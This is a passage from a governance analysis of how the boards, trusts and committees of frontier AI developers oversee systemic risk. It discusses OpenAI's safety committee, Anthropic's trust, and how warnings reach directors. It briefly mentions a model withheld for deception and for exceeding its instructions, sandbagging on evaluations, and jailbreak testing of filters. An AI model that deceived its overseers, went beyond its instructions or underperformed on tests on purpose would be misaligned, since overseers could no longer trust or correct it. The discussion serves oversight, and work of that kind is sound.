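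The committee has reviewed releases. In 2024, for example, it examined the safety criteria and test results for OpenAI's o1 model before its launch. Reviewing a model and allowing its release is a normal part of oversight, but it is little evidence of whether the members would refuse one.

The closest thing to a test came on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the model scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the concerns to the company's researchers and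 does not mention the committee.

There seems to be no public evidence that the committee itself has ever delayed a release. It may have pressed for the GPT-6.1 decision in private, or only received a report after managers had made it. Managers may also have acted because they expected the committee to object, in which case it influenced the decision without stepping in. Weissman's complaint about missing evidence is therefore fair, but without that evidence we can't conclude that the committee is passive either.

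A change within OpenAI may have made the committee's job harder. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 the company disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risk, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. Constantin (2026) argues in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no single team now has a full view of the risks. If so, the committee depends more on one executive to combine the separate assessments, and its members have more reason to question the research leaders directly. OpenAI could also publish a short notice whenever the committee clears, delays or attaches conditions to a major release, which would give outsiders their first real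 evidence of how the committee uses its powers.

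## Can a body outside the board do the overseeing instead?

OpenAI's safety committee belongs to the board of a nonprofit, so it is already outside the operating company. The EU Code similarly allows any signatory to assign oversight to a "suitable independent body" instead of its own directors. Such a body could in principle oversee as well as directors can, but few that exist today would. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerful, but its main power is to choose the directors, who then do the overseeing. Ethics boards usually only advise, and internal councils tend to consist of people whose own work needs checking.

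### What a substitute for the board needs

Company law gives a board access to information, some independence and the power to act. Directors of a Delaware company can inspect its books and records, the outside directors do not work for the chief executive, and the board can dismiss the chief executive. A council has these advantages only if its founding documents provide them.

Information is the easiest of the three to arrange, because the Code already requires signatories to keep their overseers informed. A council also needs to be able to request information it hasn't been given, such as the full results of a test summarized in one line.

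An outside body's independence depends on who appoints, pays and can remove its members, and on who can change its rules. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, operates through a trust. The individual trustees can amend the trust agreement only with the consent of Meta and of a corporate trustee (Oversight Board, 2023). That clause doesn't let Meta weaken the agreement alone, but it does let Meta block amendments that would strengthen the board.

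The Code does not expressly require the body to have any power, and Measure 8.1 never mentions a veto, so a company could argue that overseeing means watching and commenting. But the body replaces people who can dismiss executives for ignoring them. If executives can ignore the substitute without consequence, the provision has little practical effect, which the EU principle of *effet utile* is meant to prevent. The body need not be able to dismiss anyone. It might instead have the power to delay a release or force a vote of the full board.

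Even the power to dismiss a chief executive can fail. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety, so the episode did not test safety oversight. Still, overseers who expect to use this power should first consider whether staff will accept the dismissal.

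### How Anthropic's trust began

Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it has worked on the trust since the company's earliest days. Under the plan, five people with no financial stake in the company would select and remove some of its directors, a share that would grow over time to a majority of the board. Anthropic's outside lawyers, who drafted the arrangement, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the founders believed AI might soon become immensely powerful.

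The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists four of them in October 2026, with the fifth seat empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
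- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

The trust took until April 2026 to fill a majority of the board, and its directors then outnumbered the others for only a few weeks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous writer, explains that four of the seven seats belonged to the trust, two to common shareholders and one to investors with preferred shares. Jay Kreps left one of the trust's seats in May, and it was still empty on 7 October, which left three directors on each side. Under the company's certificate at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust gave an advantage to the executives it exists to check by leaving its seat empty for months.

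### The structure at listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days earlier, kept the arrangement the company had set out in October. Under that arrangement, the company has five classes of stock, and the two that matter most for control have one share each.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|
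| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One vote per share, but together at most 49.9% of general votes |
| F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors; no general votes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them |

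General votes decide most matters that come before shareholders, including who fills the three board seats that the trust does not control. Judging by Lichtenberg's figures, the co-founders own about a tenth of the company, but their special share gives them a majority of these votes. The listing also gave them the power to fill one of the three seats that preferred investors used to fill.

The trust may also be unable to choose a majority of the board on its own. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, notes that the company's charter sets additional approval requirements for one of the trust's seats. If the trust needs someone else's agreement to fill that seat, it can choose only three of the seven directors alone.

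The founders' control can end. If most of them cannot agree on how to use their share, it generally follows the split among Class A holders, and it disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in their joint company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that once the founders' share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms make it slow for ordinary shareholders to replace a board, but they should hinder the trust less, as long as it can still remove its directors between elections.

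Because the trust controls most board seats, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and does not need a fully independent committee for nominating directors. It uses this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust picks its own directors regardless, so the exemption matters mainly for the other three seats, but it still means that an executive helps choose some of the people who will judge her work.

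### The board's own risk committee

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. According to KSL, the members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and both hold board seats that belong to the trust.

With this committee in place, it matters less for Anthropic whether an outside body can do the overseeing, because a committee of two outside directors fits the Code's ordinary condition for oversight much more easily than a trust does. The committee's size is a concern, however, because if one member is ill or has a conflict of interest, only one person is left to oversee systemic risk at one of the world's most capable AI developers. Narasimhan also already has a full-time job.

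Anthropic's filing, as Sharma summarises it, describes a committee that "helps oversee" the safety and security of models. The company decides case by case whether to delay a model, restrict access to it or withhold it. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit mandate for management to defer to the board on such decisions. The company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, gives the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final word on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plans to develop or deploy a model.

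### What the trust hears and what it can stop

The trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. The first is relevant to systemic risk because a model in someone else's hands is outside Anthropic's control. An ordinary product launch would not obviously trigger the notice, since the model stays on Anthropic's own systems.

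Informally, the trustees learn more. Weinberg, a reporter for The Information, wrote in August 2026 that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, citing a person familiar with the matter. A trustee who listens to the board's discussion of a model knows roughly what the directors know about it. This is useful, but the trust still depends on the same management papers as the board, and the company could presumably stop inviting the trustees.

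The trust rarely makes decisions directly. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's reading of the filing, Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The main exception is that the trust, like the board, must approve a risk report that relies heavily on the danger rivals' models already pose.

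In other cases, a trustee who opposed a release would have to work through the board. The trustees would first press their objection with the directors. If that failed, they could replace some of the directors they had elected, and the new majority could order a delay or replace the chief executive. Finding even one suitable director took the trust months in 2026, while a launch might be days away. The threat of removal may be enough, since a director who knows that the trustees are unhappy has a reason to act before they do. But this power is better suited to correcting a board that has neglected safety for a year than to stopping an imminent release.

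### Is the trust powerless?

Anthropic's case for the trust rests largely on the trustees' incentives. In its announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic described the trustees as independent of management and investors because they own no stock in the company and do not share in its profits. Weinberg puts their pay at hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That is enough to make a trustee want to keep the post, but the pay doesn't rise when a model sells well. The trust also has a public platform in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trustees.

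AI Lab Watch made the best-known case against the trust well before the filing, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. AI Lab Watch complained that Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The October filing largely resolves the complaint about secrecy. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its registration statement, so outsiders can now check the trust's powers.

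The filing largely confirms the critics' suspicion that stockholders could overrule the trust, but the stockholders who matter have changed. Public investors pose little threat because their shares can never carry a majority of general votes. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and the employees can overrule the trust if they act together. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had reported a month before the filing that employees would get a special class of stock to break ties on some corporate matters. The founders include the chief executive and the president, so two of the people the trust is supposed to check belong to the group that could overrule it. Anthropic's employees could help to undo the trust's decisions by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees undid their board's decision in 2023 by threatening to leave.

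Requiring employees' votes is still a real protection. Anthropic's staff may resist a founder who wants to remove a safeguard, and persuading thousands of people is harder than persuading seven. But many employees own shares, so they also gain when the company grows quickly.

The filing does not show whether the trust would act against the wishes of the people who run Anthropic. The trustees have chosen directors, but there seems to be no public case of them removing one or refusing to approve a risk report. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character" of five people, and noted that the founders helped to select the first trustees. Trustees who choose their own successors may become more independent of the founders over time, but they may also keep choosing people who think as they do.

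Outsiders would also have difficulty enforcing the trust agreement. According to Sharma, outside shareholders can sue under it only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting shares for a year and keep them until the case ends. Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares in the offering, slightly less than 5 percent of the company, so even an investor who bought all of them would probably fall short of that threshold. The trustees, the company and the founders' joint company can also enforce the agreement, but they are the parties to any likely dispute.

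"Powerless" is therefore too strong. A body that can replace most of a board has more power over a company than almost any ethics council. Mowshowitz's criticism that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety, is more accurate. The trust can ensure that Anthropic has serious directors but has no evident means of examining a model.

Some critics have the opposite worry, that outside guardians are too hard to remove. One critic, interviewed by Fortune (2026) about OpenAI, cited Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, the deal left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, and the two sides later fought in court. The critic argued that a guardian's mandate stays fixed while the world changes. This is a reasonable argument against giving an outside body broad, permanent control over a business. It is weaker against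 a narrow power to delay dangerous releases, because someone will probably still need to check such releases as models become more capable.

### Ethics boards

A developer without a trust could set up an ethics board, a group of outsiders or staff who review the company's conduct. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) offers options instead of a single model, covering five design choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal form, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. The board might advise the directors, oversee releases, or serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. It might sit inside the company or in a separate legal entity.

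These five choices largely determine whether an ethics board could replace the board of directors as overseer. Legal form and membership affect its independence, resources affect how much it can find out, and it has power only if its decisions are binding. If the company gets even one of the five wrong, executives may ignore the ethics board.

The paper discusses two failures that show how fragile these bodies can be. Google announced an external advisory council on AI in March 2019 and dissolved it little more than a week later, after protests over some of its members. A council that a company can dissolve so easily offers no protection against that company. Axon, which makes Tasers, had a more established ethics board. In 2022 a majority of its members advised against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. Axon then announced plans to develop such drones for use in schools, and nine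 members resigned. The company soon paused the project, so the resignations had an effect. But members can only resign once, which leaves the company with fewer people willing to object.

An outside body can make binding decisions. Meta, for example, must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. But Meta loses very little by complying, compared with what a frontier developer would lose by holding back its best model for three months. A developer will therefore find it much harder to give outsiders a binding say over releases, and one that does deserves more credit than one that only appoints distinguished advisers.

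### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils of its own staff. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the company's chief operating officer, that reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles. An AGI Safety Council under Shane Legg, a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist, analyses risks from highly capable future systems and recommends safety measures.

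These councils probably understand the company's models better than any outside body could. Members can talk to the engineers who trained a model, and colleagues may tell them things they would never put in a report to outsiders. The councils can also influence a project early, when it is still easy to change.

A council led by managers is not independent of management. The Code mentions councils only as examples of an independent body, and a council whose chairs report to the chief executive can't credibly oversee the chief executive's decisions.

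The councils fit better in other parts of Commitment 8, where they could help with support and monitoring under an executive who meets the Code's condition for that role. The chief operating officer might qualify, depending on their other duties, but a chief scientist probably would not. Google would still need a separate overseer, such as a committee of Alphabet's outside directors.

### Which of them could count under the Code?

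| Body | Information | Independence | Power | Could it count as the overseer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trust | Notice of some major actions; informal access to board meetings | Strong towards investors, weaker towards the founders | Can replace most directors; approves some risk reports | Plausibly, if Anthropic gave it the task and staff |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Rights under the 2025 agreements | Partial, because most nonprofit directors also served on the company's board | Can halt a release | Yes, if its members are independent enough |
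| Advisory ethics board | Whatever the company shares | Depends on who appoints and removes members | None beyond persuasion and resignation | Doubtful |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Very good | None from management | Internal review and recommendations | No, but they could support and monitor |

The trust chooses Anthropic's overseers but does not itself oversee the company's processes and measures for systemic risk, which is what the Code calls for. Anthropic could close this gap by formally assigning that task to the trust, sending it every risk report, and paying for a few analysts who work only for the trustees. It has little reason to do so while its board committee can satisfy the Code. The trust is more useful as a check on that committee, because it can replace the members if they fail to do their job.

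An ethics board could count as the overseeing body if a company designed it for the purpose. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer, decides that its small board has no time for systemic risk and sets up a council of five outsiders instead. A contract gives the council access to test results and staff, a multi-year budget that executives can't cut, and the right to delay any release for 30 days while the full board reconsiders. Members serve a single fixed term, and only Larkfield's outside directors can appoint or remove them. Executives could still release a model over the council's objections, but only after persuading the board, which would have the objections to consider.

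## How much must directors know about AI?

The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires the people who test a model for dangerous abilities to be qualified for the work, but sets no such requirement for the directors who oversee them. Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are testing for. Its examples of suitable qualifications are a relevant doctorate or equivalent research or engineering experience, having designed a recognised evaluation method, and three years' work in a directly relevant field.

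The Code has no such list for overseers. The conditions that let a company presume it has complied require the executives who own the risks, and any independent oversight body, to be "suitable". The clause on board committees omits the word. A company could therefore meet the condition with a committee whose members had never read a model evaluation.

Measure 8.2 comes closest to setting a knowledge requirement for directors. The resources it covers include "access to information and knowledge" for everyone with a responsibility for systemic risk, including those who oversee it. But directors can have access to knowledge without being experts themselves, so a board of generalists with good advisers would probably satisfy the measure as well as a board of experts would. A committee with neither expertise nor advisers would struggle to satisfy it.

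### What other EU rules require

EU law is stricter about bank boards. Under Article 91 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank's management body must collectively have enough knowledge, skills and experience to understand the bank's activities and main risks. Because this requirement is collective, one director may know about lending and another about financial markets.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, covers how well banks, insurers and other financial firms withstand computer failures and cyberattacks. It places the duty to understand technology risk on individuals. Article 5(4), as reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, requires members of the management body to maintain "sufficient knowledge and skills to understand and assess ICT risk" (ICT is information and communication technology) and to take regular training that matches the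 level of risk. Florence School of Banking and Finance's *Digital operational resilience starts at the top* concludes that board members must set aside time to learn.

The cybersecurity directive NIS2 has a similar rule for organisations in critical sectors such as energy, transport and health. Article 20 requires member states to make training compulsory for members of management bodies, so that they can identify risks and assess how their organisation manages them.

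The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, expects every member of a bank's management body to know enough about technology and security risks and to train at least once a year, according to Skadden's *ECB Mandates Board Expertise in Addressing ICT and Security Risks* (2024). At least one non-executive should also have recent practical expertise, and the ECB suggests five years' experience as an adequate threshold.

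None of these rules applies to a company merely because it builds frontier models, although a developer with a large cloud business may come under NIS2 for that business. The reason behind the rules still applies, since directors of an AI developer, like those of a bank, depend on specialists whose work they could not do themselves. The details are harder to copy. Few people have worked on AI safety for even five years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. The Code allows for this in its rules for evaluators, who can substitute equivalent experience for the three years if their field is new. Yearly training would also leave directors well behind at a company that releases a new model every few weeks.

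### What a director has to judge

Larkfield, the fictional developer, has a model that scored 57 percent on a hacking test. The company's stricter safeguards are meant for models that score 60 or higher, and its board has approved a safety margin of five points. An outside director who reads the evaluation must make at least three judgements.

One question is whether the test could have missed an ability. A high score shows that a model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to draw it out. A model may do much better with more computing time for each answer, better software tools or some extra training. It may also refuse to attempt dangerous tasks, or deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The Code therefore requires testers to be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. It also describes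 at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A competent director might ask whether the testers had the same tools, time and freedom to retrain the model as a serious attacker would have, and whether the score was still rising when they stopped. If it was, the score of 57 is a minimum rather than an estimate. If the head of research replies that the team used the standard settings, the director should ask for more tests.

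The safety margin is easy to misunderstand because it looks precise. Under the Code, it must account for improvements to the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments were in the past. A director could ask which of these problems the five points cover and how far off the assessment of the last model was. If customers' own tools raised the previous model's score by eight points within a few months, five points is too little. A larger margin on a hacking test doesn't protect against a faulty safeguard, so Larkfield would have to allow for that separately.

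Suppose Larkfield also relies on a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking. The more a company's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more broadly and deeply the Code requires the company to test it. The tests should include deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules. A director could usefully ask who tried to break the filter, how long they had, and what got through. A report that nothing got through means little if two employees spent only an afternoon trying. It would be far more reassuring if outside specialists had found two holes in a month and then confirmed that the repairs worked.

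Directors do not need to write code to ask these three questions, which they could take from a checklist. Recognising an evasive answer and knowing what to ask next is harder. Looking at some of the evidence directly would help. The Model Report that goes to the AI Office must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a patient director could learn a good deal by reading them with someone who can explain them.

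### Experts, basic literacy or advisers

One way to get this knowledge is to put a specialist on the board. A specialist can notice that a test is missing, which is difficult for people who can only judge what managers show them. The specialist also hears every board discussion, and the other directors can ask them basic questions in private without embarrassment.

But no single specialist knows about every risk. A professor of machine learning, for example, may know very little about viruses. The Code names four risks, ranging from biological weapons to the manipulation of whole populations, and requires evaluators to know the particular risk they test for.

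The other directors may also defer to the specialist. If two members of a three-person committee always follow the third on technical questions, only one person is effectively overseeing them. The chair can reduce this risk by asking the others for their views first, and by having the specialist explain their reasoning in terms the others can challenge. A second specialist with a different background would help more, if the company can find one.

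Another approach, closer to DORA's, is to require every director to have basic knowledge of AI. This makes deference less likely, because directors who understand what a safety margin is for can tell when an argument about it makes no sense. It is also fairly cheap. The main danger is false confidence, since a short course teaches vocabulary more easily than judgement. And if the company's own researchers teach the course, directors will learn to see the risks much as the executives do.

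A board can also consist of generalists who hire independent advisers. Generalists may be better than researchers at dealing with a forceful chief executive, and the board can choose a different adviser for each risk. However, the board must recognise that it needs advice before it can ask for any, and if its advisers disagree, the generalists still have to choose between them.

Larkfield's head of research and its risk officer disagree over whether the model is really below the tier, and their dispute shows the limits of each approach. Generalists without advisers would be tempted to believe whichever executive they trusted more. Directors with some training would probably ask for another test. A specialist could say what the test should involve and whether a week was long enough, and an outside adviser could run it.

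A frontier developer should combine the three, much as the European Central Bank expects banks to have both general knowledge and a specialist. The committee that oversees systemic risk needs at least one member who has worked on testing or controlling advanced models. Its other members need enough knowledge to disagree with that person, and the committee needs money for advisers on subjects such as biology. Directors outside the committee can know less, but those who vote on the risk limits should at least understand what the limits and margins mean.

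### OpenAI appoints a specialist

A machine learning professor, Zico Kolter, already chaired OpenAI's safety committee. Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, told Fortune (2025) that Kolter's background made sense for the role. Calvin was less sure whether board members would take OpenAI's new safety commitments seriously.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and the committee that can halt a release. He is one of the best-known researchers in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he led that research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He later founded a nonprofit research centre and worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. This experience makes him unusually well prepared to ask whether a test has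 missed something.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he wanted to provide expertise at a critical moment. He believes that AI may soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then grow very quickly, and that people might permanently lose control of the resulting systems. He put the risk at roughly 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but stressed that these numbers only expressed his own beliefs. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that his appointment neither endorsed nor criticised OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify.

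A director who says publicly that the company is not on track is unlikely to automatically approve what managers propose. The OpenAI Foundation gave a similar reason for choosing him, calling him an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate.

His appointment also shows a possible drawback of expertise, because much of his experience comes from the company he now oversees. In the discussion below his statement, readers asked about an agreement restricting criticism of OpenAI, which he had signed when he left the company. He confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement, disputed one reader's account of its legal and practical effect, and said he held no OpenAI shares. At least one reader who had shared the concern found his explanation reasonable.

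Another commenter, who had also been affiliated with OpenAI, objected that ties to the company had led safety researchers to behave with less integrity, and expected Christiano to stop speaking frankly about AI companies. Someone else replied that it could make sense for some researchers to join powerful institutions and give up some of their freedom to speak publicly, while others stay independent. That is a fair defence of one appointment, but if most leading specialists took such posts, outsiders would have fewer independent critics to turn to.

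Christiano's role on OpenAI's committee also limits his work for the government. He kept his post as a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, in that post he will stay out of all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations. The recusal is necessary, but it means that a public body that evaluates the whole industry loses some of an experienced evaluator's help.

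### Anthropic's trustees

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elect their own successors, and they have recently chosen people whose experience is mainly in fields other than AI. When Ben Bernanke joined in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) emphasised his understanding of economic crises and wrote that the trustees have expertise in a wide range of areas.

Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, followed in October. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) reports that he had advised the university's largest faculty on generative AI and helped write guidance and secure access to models, including Anthropic's Claude. He said he uses AI in his research every day, has faced hard questions about it as a teacher, and, as a grandfather, wants to help ensure that it benefits humanity in the long term.

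Using AI tools is different from testing them for dangerous abilities, and neither Stubbs's research nor his advisory work was mainly about AI safety. His scientific training is still relevant, because a physicist who works on cosmology has to ask whether an instrument could have missed a signal and how large the measurement error is. Two of Larkfield's three questions are much like these.

Before Stubbs joined, Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, observed that the trust seemed well equipped on foreign policy and economic disruption but less so on alignment and loss of control. Kingston noted that Bernanke had endorsed a book warning about the dangers of advanced AI, though worrying about a risk does not make someone an expert on it. A week after Stubbs's appointment, Mowshowitz made the similar criticism that the trust is not an AI safety body.

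The criticism is largely right. Anthropic's registration statement lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise, followed by national security, public policy and social enterprise. The four trustees in October 2026 matched the other three fields much better than AI safety. The original trustees were a closer fit, because Anthropic's executives had picked them partly for expertise in AI safety, according to an account quoted in a discussion on AI Lab Watch's post.

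This would matter less if the directors themselves had the missing knowledge, since the trust's main job is to choose them. But the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, are not AI safety specialists either. They do have useful experience. Narasimhan, who heads a drug company, has experience deciding whether trial results justify selling a product that could hurt people. When Liddell joined, Anthropic praised his record in technology, public service and governance, and he argued that governing a transformative technology matters as much as the technology itself.

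But good governance does not enable the committee to judge whether a test was too easy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, probably knows more about frontier models than anyone else on Anthropic's board, but his decisions are the ones the committee is supposed to check. Unless Narasimhan and Liddell have strong independent advisers, they will have to rely on him or his staff to answer technical questions.

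Generalists can have industry ties too. The Harvard Crimson reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a trustee from January 2026, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first global affairs officer. Trustees who might want a job at the company have a reason to avoid annoying its executives, even though they own no shares. Anthropic could reduce this problem by barring trustees and outside directors from working there for a few years after they step down. The trustees could also add expertise without replacing anyone, because one of the five seats was still empty in October. An alignment researcher with no plans to work for Anthropic would be a good choice.

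## How should risk information reach the board?

Directors who know what to ask about a safety test still need to learn when there is a reason to ask. Nearly everything a board learns about systemic risk comes from the company's own staff and passes through several layers of managers, each with some reason to make the news sound better. Information can reach the board by four main routes: regular reports from management, a risk officer who can go straight to the directors, independent checks by internal auditors and outside assessors, and concerns that staff raise themselves. All four can fail, but usually for different reasons, so a board is safer if it uses several.

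### How a warning fades

A warning can be lost on its way to the board even when nobody lies and everyone could defend their edit. Suppose a tester at Larkfield, the fictional developer, writes that a new model scored 57 percent on a hacking test, that the score was still rising when time ran out, and that better tools would probably take it past the limit of 60. The team leader reports a score below the limit "with some uncertainty". The head of research leaves out the uncertainty because every test has some. The board papers show only a green dot beside the word "cyber".

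Small losses at each layer add up quickly. If each of four layers passes on 80 percent of the worrying details, only about 41 percent reach the board (0.8 to the fourth power). These figures are invented, but Campos and colleagues use the same logic when they warn that senior managers hear only a fraction of the bad news.

Managers at different layers have different motives for softening risk information. A team leader wants to look competent, a head of research wants to release the model, and a chief executive may not want directors to interfere. Information can also be softened innocently, because directors can't read thousands of pages and somebody has to summarise them. A reader who hasn't seen the original will struggle to tell a fair summary from a soft one. Telling managers to be frank is therefore not enough, and directors also need something written by people other than the managers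 to compare with the summary.

### Reports from management

Regular reports from managers will always be the board's main source of risk information, because managers know what happened and can explain it. The weakness of these reports is that managers choose what to include, even though the board is judging their decisions.

In recorded testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, two of the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 described a severe failure to inform the board. Helen Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media and that she was used to directors not being informed, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Tasha McCauley said the nonprofit structure needed the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed. She described "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies and resistance to oversight,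 The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

Both witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and Musk's side used such testimony to argue that OpenAI had concealed critical decisions from its board. Altman also testified (Fortune, 2026). The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026), but the verdict does not settle what managers told the directors. The point about ChatGPT could be true even if managers were not dishonest. OpenAI released it as a research preview, and managers may have misjudged it as too unimportant to mention, which would have left the board just as uninformed.

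A board should therefore decide for itself which events are important enough to report and what each report must contain. Larkfield's directors could ask for the same four items every time: each score beside its limit, the tests that staff planned but did not run, any disagreement between the executive responsible for the risk and the one who monitors it, and a page by the testers that nobody else may edit. A fixed format would help directors notice when something is missing and ask about it.

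### A risk officer with direct access

A chief risk officer who has no role in research or products has less reason to soften bad news. The Code's preset conditions call for such an executive to monitor systemic risk, but they do not mention a direct reporting line to the board, without which the appointment only adds a layer of management.

A risk officer with a formal right to report directly to the board may still fail to warn it of a risk. The chief executive usually sets the officer's pay and can dismiss them, so the officer may save direct appeals for emergencies and recognise an emergency too late. The officer also gets most of their information from the research teams, who may not share everything.

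The risk officer should have to meet the board committee alone at every meeting, as a routine part of the job. This works better than a right to go over the chief executive's head, because an officer who chooses to use that right is making an accusation. The company should also need the committee's agreement before it dismisses the officer or cuts their pay.

The officer must also be able to check what colleagues say. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, that Altman once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She testified that she did not believe him. This is one person's account of one conversation, but a company can make such claims easy to verify by requiring the general counsel to confirm every exemption from review in writing and copy the confirmation to the board's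 committee.

### The case for internal audit

A risk officer is still an executive who helps run the system. Schuett argues that frontier developers also need internal auditors who report to the board, partly because the risks of frontier AI are inherently hard to assess. A company can therefore follow a poor procedure for years without any obvious sign that it is poor, and the people who designed it are not the best judges of it.

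Schuett expects three benefits from internal audit. Internal auditors could identify risk management practices that do not work, such as a safety review that always happens after the company has fixed the launch date. They could give the board a more accurate picture of the current level of risk and whether the company's practices are adequate for it. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, letting staff reach the board without going through their managers.

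He concedes that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine the practical choices that determine how serious these limits are. Friction depends largely on what the auditors examine:

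- Audits of a model, such as checking whether tests for dangerous abilities are valid, give the most direct evidence about danger. They also need scarce specialists, can hold up a release, and go out of date fastest.
- Audits of the systems around a model, such as access controls and monitoring, cause less disruption and stay relevant for longer.
- Audits of governance, such as who may approve a release and how warnings travel upwards, are the cheapest and most durable. But they can miss technical failures. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had documented risk registers and incident policies when hackers exploited a known flaw that it had not repaired in 2017.

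Speed is a harder problem for internal audit. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, while Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days. An annual audit would cover about three releases, and its findings could be out of date within months. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks and provides only limited assurance. Internal audit is therefore too slow to alert the board to new risks, but it can test whether warnings reach the board intact. An auditor could take ten worrying test results from the past year, trace each one up to the board, and compare what the tester wrote with what the directors read.

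Auditors are at particular risk of capture by management at young companies still run by their founders, because they may have to criticise the founder who hired all their colleagues. The board can help by approving the audit plan instead of leaving that to management. Auditors who come from the safety team need a waiting period before they review controls they helped design.
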